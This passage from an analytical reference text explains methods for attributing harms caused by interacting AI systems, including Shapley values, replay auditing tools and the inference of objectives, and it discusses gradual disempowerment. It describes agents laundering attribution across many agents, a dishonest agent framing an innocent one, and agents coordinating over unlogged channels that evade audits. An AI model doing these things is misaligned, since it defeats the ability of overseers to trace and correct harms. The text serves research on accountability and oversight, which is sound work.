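The outage reduces output by 80 pages, but AI's arrival had increased it by only 20. An outage study would therefore overstate AI's effect on output by a factor of four. It would also find no effect on employment, even though AI had eliminated six of the ten jobs, because nobody would hire six translators for a single day. As with X's feed algorithm, the effect of removing AI isn't the reverse of the effect of introducing it.

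Other kinds of adaptation make the effect of an outage smaller than the effect of AI's arrival. Wu cites research in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it was unavailable, apparently because they had learned from it. Workers can also switch to a rival service or postpone a task until the system returns. The traders' rebound suggests that some had only delayed their releases.

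A longer withdrawal would give the agency time to rehire but wouldn't recreate the original situation. Some of the six translators would have changed careers, and young people who might have replaced them would have studied something else. Customers used to the lower price might refuse to pay the old one. After a year without AI, the agency might have seven translators and produce 70 pages a day. Those figures would reflect its recovery from losing AI, so they wouldn't show how it would have developed if AI had never arrived.

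## Which of many interacting AI systems caused a joint harm

When many AI systems cause a harm together, people usually want to know what one of them contributed. An outage doesn't isolate that contribution, because it takes an AI service away from all its users at once. Removing only the one system may change nothing.

Suppose ten trading programs own shares in the same company, and the share price crashes if at least five of them sell on the same morning. All ten sell, and the price crashes. If any one program had kept its shares, the other nine would still have caused a crash, so no single program is a but-for cause. But if none had sold, there would have been no crash. Lawyers and philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

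The but-for test works for groups. If any six of the ten programs had been absent, only four would have sold, and the price would have held. But there are 210 such groups, and the test gives no basis for choosing among them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each program's responsibility over every order in which the ten programs could sell. The fifth sale triggers the crash, so the fifth program in each order gets all the responsibility for that order. Each program is fifth in a tenth of the orders, so its average share is a tenth. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) reviews earlier uses of this method for dividing blame and studies agents whose behaviour is partly random.

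Shapley shares always add up to the whole, which is convenient for splitting a bill, but they can hide how the harm came about. The table shows these shares when all ten programs sell and the number of sales needed for a crash varies. It also shows the degree of responsibility, a measure Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004. Here, a program's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest group that includes it and whose removal would have prevented the crash.

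| Sales needed for a crash | Does removing one program prevent it? | Smallest removal that prevents it | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10 programs | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 5 | No | 6 programs | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| 9 | No | 2 programs | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 10 | Yes | 1 program | 1 | 1/10 |

A regulator who knew only the Shapley shares couldn't tell whether to stop one program or all ten. The degree of responsibility shows this, but its values don't add up to one, so the regulator can't use them to divide a fine without a further rule.

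Shapley shares also depend on what counts as one system. Suppose one vendor runs six of the ten programs, and four other vendors run one each. If each program counts as one system, the large vendor's share of responsibility is 60%. If each vendor counts as one system, its share is 100%, because the other four can never reach five sales without it. The large vendor is also a but-for cause of the crash, although no individual program it runs is.

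A company could exploit the difficulty of tracing a joint harm to any one AI system by splitting a harmful task among many interchangeable agents. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call this "attribution laundering" and consider it the typical way attempts to hold groups of AI agents accountable will fail.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested several attribution methods on 545 simulated payment failures with known causes. In a typical case, a software agent closes an order without shipping the goods because the message confirming payment never arrived. In 70 cases, two messages were faulty and either fault alone would have caused the loss. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in none of these cases. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose repair would prevent the loss identified it in all 70, as did Shapley values. In another 126 cases, two faults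 caused harm only in combination, so repairing either one prevented the loss and the one-at-a-time method worked.

Sharma also tried a method that varied only the agent's own decisions. In every case where the messages were at fault, it attributed the loss to the agent, for losses of $114,383. Sharma points out that this was inevitable because the method could not identify a message as the cause. Shapley values have the same weakness if an investigator leaves the real cause off the list of contributors, since the entire loss is divided among those listed. Sharma could re-run each case exactly because the simulated agents followed fixed rules, but agents built on language models are harder to re-run.

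### When the other systems react

Now suppose the ten programs react to one another's sales. For every $1 million of shares the ten sell in total, each program sells another $80,000. If one program sells $1 million by mistake, the ten together sell another $0.8 million in response, then $0.64 million in response to that, and so on. Total sales are $1 million/(1 − 0.8), or $5 million.

How much of the $5 million in sales the mistake caused depends on whether we let the other nine programs react to its absence. If we do, nobody sells anything, so the mistake caused all $5 million. If we instead hold their sales at the actual $3.6 million, the faulty program would still have sold 8% of the total in response to them without the mistake, making a total of $3.91 million. By this calculation, the mistake caused only $1.09 million of sales.

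More data can't settle which number is right. With a perfect log of every sale and the source code of all ten programs, an investigator could correctly calculate both. The calculations differ only in what the investigator holds fixed when working out what would have happened without the mistake. The investigator therefore has to choose a definition of the effect, whereas in most of the problems in earlier sections the definition was clear but the data couldn't determine the value.

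Which figure to use depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know what fixing the bug would have prevented needs the $5 million figure. If a court decides that the owners of the other nine programs are responsible for how their own software reacts, $1.09 million is closer to what it needs.

There are further options if every program makes its own sale of $1 million, which brings the total to $50 million. We can imagine away one program's original sale, or the whole program, including its reactions to the others:

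| What we imagine away | Fall in sales if the other nine may react | Fall in sales if the other nine are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| One program's original sale | $5.0 million | $1.1 million |
| The whole program | $17.9 million | $5.0 million |

If all ten owners received a bill for $17.9 million, the bills would total $179 million for $50 million of sales. Bills for $1.1 million each would total $11 million, only about a fifth of those sales.

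*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses counterfactuals to trace how one action leads to an outcome. In one simulated case, a doctor and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the doctor had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The method attributes 46% of this effect to what the doctor and the AI would have done afterwards, and 54% to the change in the patient's condition. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), also found that much of an action's effect often passes through the behaviour of other agents.

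This kind of split can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose a new drug saves a patient only if the doctor also adjusts the later treatment to suit it, and the adjustment does nothing without the drug. Triantafyllou and colleagues' formula first calculates the effect of the later actions alone, which is zero, so it attributes the whole effect to the patient's condition. A formula that started with the patient's condition would attribute the whole effect to the later actions.

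### Two explanations for the same log

An investigator who doesn't have the source code faces an identification problem as well. Suppose an agent approves half of all loans, whether another agent sends it a warning or not. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The agent ignores the warning and in effect tosses a coin for each loan.
- The agent still tosses a coin, but a warning reverses its decision on every loan.

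Both explanations would produce the same records, even in a large experiment that sent warnings at random. But if the agent approves a particular loan without a warning and the borrower defaults, a warning would have made no difference under the first explanation and would have prevented the loss under the second.

Triantafyllou and colleagues note that different causal models can fit the same behaviour but give different answers to such counterfactuals. They therefore assume that chance works in a consistent direction, so that chance factors that favour approval without a warning also favour it with one. This rules out the second explanation. But the assumption is compatible with any pattern of observed behaviour, so ordinary data could not show that it is false.

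### Replaying the log

Investigators can run the same software agents again, change one action and see what happens, which they can't do with people.

HANSARD is a design for recording what AI agents do so that investigators can replay an incident. It logs every model call, tool call, message, memory change and delegated task, at points that the agents can't bypass or control. It also stores the random seeds, model versions and tool responses needed for a replay. To measure an agent's effect, investigators replay the incident without that agent and check whether the harm still occurs. If the agents behave randomly, investigators run the replay many times and count how often it does.

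Investigators test whether an agent caused the harm by removing it, first with the other agents free to react, then with some of them held to what they originally did. Suppose agent A sends a harmful order, and agent B is a backup that would have sent it if A hadn't. If investigators remove A and leave B free to react, B sends the order and the harm still occurs. If they hold B to its original inaction, removing A prevents the harm, which shows that A was a cause.

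Pinning doesn't help with the ten traders, because the other nine really did sell. For such cases HANSARD includes a measure of how much of the harm is due to the combination of agents:

ρ = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one) / effect of removing all the agents

If five sales are enough for a crash, removing all ten programs prevents it but removing any one does not, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If a crash requires all ten, removing any one prevents it, so ρ = (1 − 10)/1 = −9. When ρ is near 1, failing to find an individual cause doesn't mean the agents were harmless. But backup agents, which engineers add to make systems reliable, would also produce high values.

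Sardianos and colleagues have not built or tested the system. They describe the question of when a replay is valid as the largest gap in their proposal.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) goes further by testing a similar system. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages that it acted on. After an incident, the software discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then uses replays to confirm which of the remaining commands were causes and grades them by degree of responsibility. For the ten traders, this would give each program a degree of 1/6. Finally, it checks whether each agent broke a rule that its operators had registered in advance. An agent can therefore be a cause of harm without being at fault, or break a rule without affecting the outcome.

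Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. A planner assigned each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen introduced errors and measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the correct one:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
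| Change one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without its rules about duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so any method that named only one culprit would miss part of the cause. Du and Chen also simulated accidents in a robot facility, including some that were nobody's fault. For those, the language models used as judges always named a culprit, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none", while Audita never named one.

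The comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen defined the correct answer using the same concepts of responsibility and duty that Audita uses, so the results partly measure how well each method matches their definition. Someone who thought that responsibility should add up to 100% would score the methods differently. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was at fault changed in about 70% of cases, although the causes stayed the same. Audita also had no advantage on an existing set of logs that researchers couldn't replay, where it named the right agent 41% of the time, against 41% to 51% for the language models.

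### What a replay requires

A replay gives an exact answer only if the software behaves as it did before. Many companies rent their models over the internet from providers that may update them without notice. Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators in that situation should sometimes decline to make any causal claim. Du and Chen's system instead repeats the replay and reports a range, along with a measure of how closely the new run follows the old one.

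The log must also contain every way the agents influenced each other. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to a channel that Audita didn't record, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it never blamed an innocent agent. Signatures don't prevent manipulation either. In 600 simulated attacks, a dishonest agent made its own harmful command depend on a message from an innocent agent, which made the innocent agent a genuine cause of the harm every time. Audita never found the innocent agent at fault, because that agent had followed its own rules.

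The number of suspected systems also limits exact calculation. Du and Chen's method can analyze a group of about eight in a second, but each additional system doubles the time. At that rate, a group of 30 would take about seven weeks.

Co-adaptation creates a further problem, because the log records only how the outside world responded to the original actions. If a replayed agent offers a customer a lower price than before, the log doesn't show whether the customer would have accepted. The investigator has to either reuse the customer's original response, which assumes the lower price would not have changed it, or guess a new one from a model of customers. A replay works best when everything that mattered happened inside the software. It can show which program started a wave of selling, but not what human investors would have done if the selling had never started.

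### Effects on people when some accounts are bots

Social platforms often have no log of this kind, and may not know which accounts belong to people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems*, a March 2026 paper by William Overman and colleagues, presents a method for such platforms to estimate how a change would affect their human users if every account received it. The platform needs only a probability that each account is human, for example from bot-detection software.

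The method relies on comparing groups with different proportions of humans. Suppose a new feature raises activity by 0.3 posts in a group that is 80% human and lowers it by 0.3 in a group that is 20% human. If h is the effect on humans and b the effect on bots, then

0.8h + 0.2b = 0.3

0.2h + 0.8b = −0.3

The solution is h = 0.5 and b = −0.5, even though nobody knows which accounts are human. The researchers also vary the share of accounts with the feature between periods, so that they can include the effects accounts have on each other. They fit an equation in which a group's activity depends on its own treatment, the share of the whole platform treated and the platform's previous activity. They then use it to calculate what humans would do if every account had the feature, and if none did.

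Overman and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer in a large enough population, under several assumptions:

- The probabilities are accurate on average, and an account's type never changes.
- The researchers assign the feature at random.
- Accounts may influence each other to different degrees, but these differences average out, so that only the platform's overall averages matter.
- The equation has the right form, and its coefficients stay the same throughout.

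They tested the method on the simulated dating site described earlier, which had 100 human accounts and 100 bots. The feature was a daily success story about a couple who had met on the site. It increased the humans' activity by 0.505 actions per round and reduced the bots' by 0.418, so the average over all accounts rose by only 0.043. With fairly accurate bot-detection probabilities, the new method missed the true effect on humans by 0.037 on average. Surprisingly, better bot detection made the estimate worse, and with the most accurate probabilities it was too low by 0.159, about a third of the true effect. Overman and colleagues suggest this happened because the groups differed too little in their composition.

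The "humans" in this test were also language models, which were instructed to find success stories motivating, while the bots were instructed to find positive posts naive. The opposite reactions were therefore part of the design, and the simulation shows only that the method can detect them. Because its coefficients stay fixed, the method also excludes much of co-adaptation. If the bots' operators noticed the success stories and reprogrammed their bots to mock them, the fitted equation would no longer apply. The method also separates effects on humans from effects on bots, but it doesn't show which bots make the platform unpleasant.

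### From a system to its objective

Even when investigators know which system caused a harm, they may not know its objective. If the videos people watch longest are also the ones they like most, a recommender that maximises viewing time will show the same videos as one that maximises likes. Investigators then cannot tell from records of the recommendations which objective the system had.

Mathematically, any behaviour fits many objectives. Doubling every score an objective assigns, or adding ten to each, leaves the best choice unchanged. An objective that gives all outcomes the same score fits any behaviour, since no choice is then better than another. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, connect this to the well-known result that behaviour doesn't generally identify the rewards behind it.

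A system's behaviour also depends on its forecasts. A system with a harmless objective and a mistaken forecast can act just like one with a harmful objective and an accurate forecast, which is one reason no one could tell from rents alone what RealPage's software was designed to maximise.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on how well an observer who has watched an AI system in one environment can predict what it will do in a different one. The paper assumes a favourable case in which the observer knows the system's objective, and the system always picks the action it expects to serve that objective best and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was watched.

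In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which changes their blood pressure. The AI's internal model of the disease could take either of two forms, which agree completely about the patients it has seen:

| | Success with treatment A | Success with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, both models | 40% | 60% |
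| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice. In their example, 40 of every 100 patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment B worked for all 40 of them, and treatment A for 20. The data don't show how the other 60 would respond to either treatment while taking the drug. The AI could therefore believe that B would work for anywhere between 40 and 100 patients, and A for between 20 and 80. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

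Now suppose that 90 of the 100 patients already had that blood pressure, and that B worked for 80 of them and A for 30. The AI must believe that B would work for at least 80 of the 100 and A for at most 40, so the observer can be sure that it won't choose A. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the ranges further. But if the observer knows that the environment will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

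These results apply to an observer who already knows the system's objective. But a system may have learned to pursue something that only coincided with the intended objective during training. Bellot and colleagues show that if nothing is known about how the two are related, past behaviour does not narrow down what the system might do in a new environment. If the two are closely related, past behaviour still narrows it down, but less than when the objective is known. An investigator who must infer the objective from behaviour therefore has a harder problem than the one these theorems solve.

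### Testing for goals by changing the environment

A researcher can rule out some candidate objectives by creating conditions in which they lead to different behaviour. For the recommender, the researcher could simulate users who watch long documentaries to the end but rarely click "like". After retraining on these users, a recommender that maximises viewing time should show more documentaries, and one that maximises likes should show fewer.

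Jørgensen and colleagues build this idea into their definition of an agent. A system counts as an agent with a particular goal if it adapts how it makes decisions, as that goal requires, whenever other parts of its environment change. They call it a non-trivial agent only if at least one such change alters its behaviour. A system that meets this condition would still count as a non-trivial agent for the objective that scores all outcomes equally, but we can't predict anything about its behaviour from that objective.

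A test can distinguish between objectives only if they would lead to different behaviour in that test. If the recommender moves towards documentaries, it might be maximising viewing time or advertising revenue, which rises with viewing time. Running the test on a live platform would also affect others on it. Film-makers might start producing more documentaries, and the researcher couldn't easily tell whether the recommender had responded to the viewers or to the film-makers. Testing a separate copy with simulated users avoids this problem but may not show how the system treats real users.

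The framework also shows that a goal can belong to a combination of systems. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a common type of learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims to maximise the actual reward, but together they do. If a change in the environment makes a different action more rewarding, the critic revises its ratings and the actor changes its choices to match. In principle, the same could happen with products from different companies. An investigator who asked each company what its product was built to maximise might then get honest answers that leave out the products' joint goal.

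Access to the training process would help more than further observation. A company's records show what it rewarded during training. An investigator could also train a second copy with a different reward and run both under the same conditions. This comparison is needed to measure the effect of an objective, as with the freelancers' writing assistant at the start of this reference. But a system may have learned to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, and testing two copies in a laboratory doesn't show how a whole market would have responded to the second one.

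Looking inside a system could address the first limit. Suppose an investigator found that a pricing program calculates its competitors' profits, and that altering this internal figure changes the prices it recommends. That would be evidence that the program takes joint profit into account, even if its usual prices also fit other explanations. A language model's own explanation of why it acted is much weaker evidence, because it may not match what determined the model's behaviour. HANSARD logs such explanations but doesn't treat them as evidence of a cause.

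### Harm from the system as a whole

AI systems may jointly cause harm even if none of them has a harmful objective. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over their societies through many small steps, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments can. Changes in one area also speed up changes in others. Companies that depend less on workers might lobby for laws that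 suit them, and those laws might make it easier to replace more workers.

Similarly, the ten trading programs each react only slightly to one another, but together their reactions turn $1 million of sales into $5 million. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each company that replaces staff with AI may be making a sensible decision, and no single decision makes a noticeable difference.

Other researchers make related arguments on a smaller scale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that studying AI agents one at a time can't fully explain how groups of them behave. These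 are good reasons to study groups of agents, but they don't show that the harm described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is likely.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in an online reply to the paper that he is sceptical people would lose control in this way if developers could make individual AI systems follow their users' intentions at little extra cost, since people could then ask their systems where current trends were leading and how to prevent an outcome they didn't want. He is more worried about small groups using AI to take power deliberately.

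The objection is strong against versions of the scenario in which people don't notice what is happening, but weaker where they notice and can't act alone. A freelancer with a perfectly loyal assistant would still learn that bidding without it loses contracts, even though everyone would be better off if nobody used one. The freelancers would have to agree to stop using them together. The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI would help people reach and enforce such agreements faster than it weakened their bargaining power, and there is little direct evidence either way.

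The methods in this section would contribute little to that evidence. Audita requires an incident at a definite moment, and Du and Chen say that gradual harms are outside its scope. Researchers would also have no single log to replay, since the scenario involves elections, laws and careers as well as software. They could test parts of the argument, such as whether governments become less responsive when they rely less on taxes from workers. Past cases, such as countries that discovered oil, could help, though they involve neither AI nor a change that reaches every country at once.
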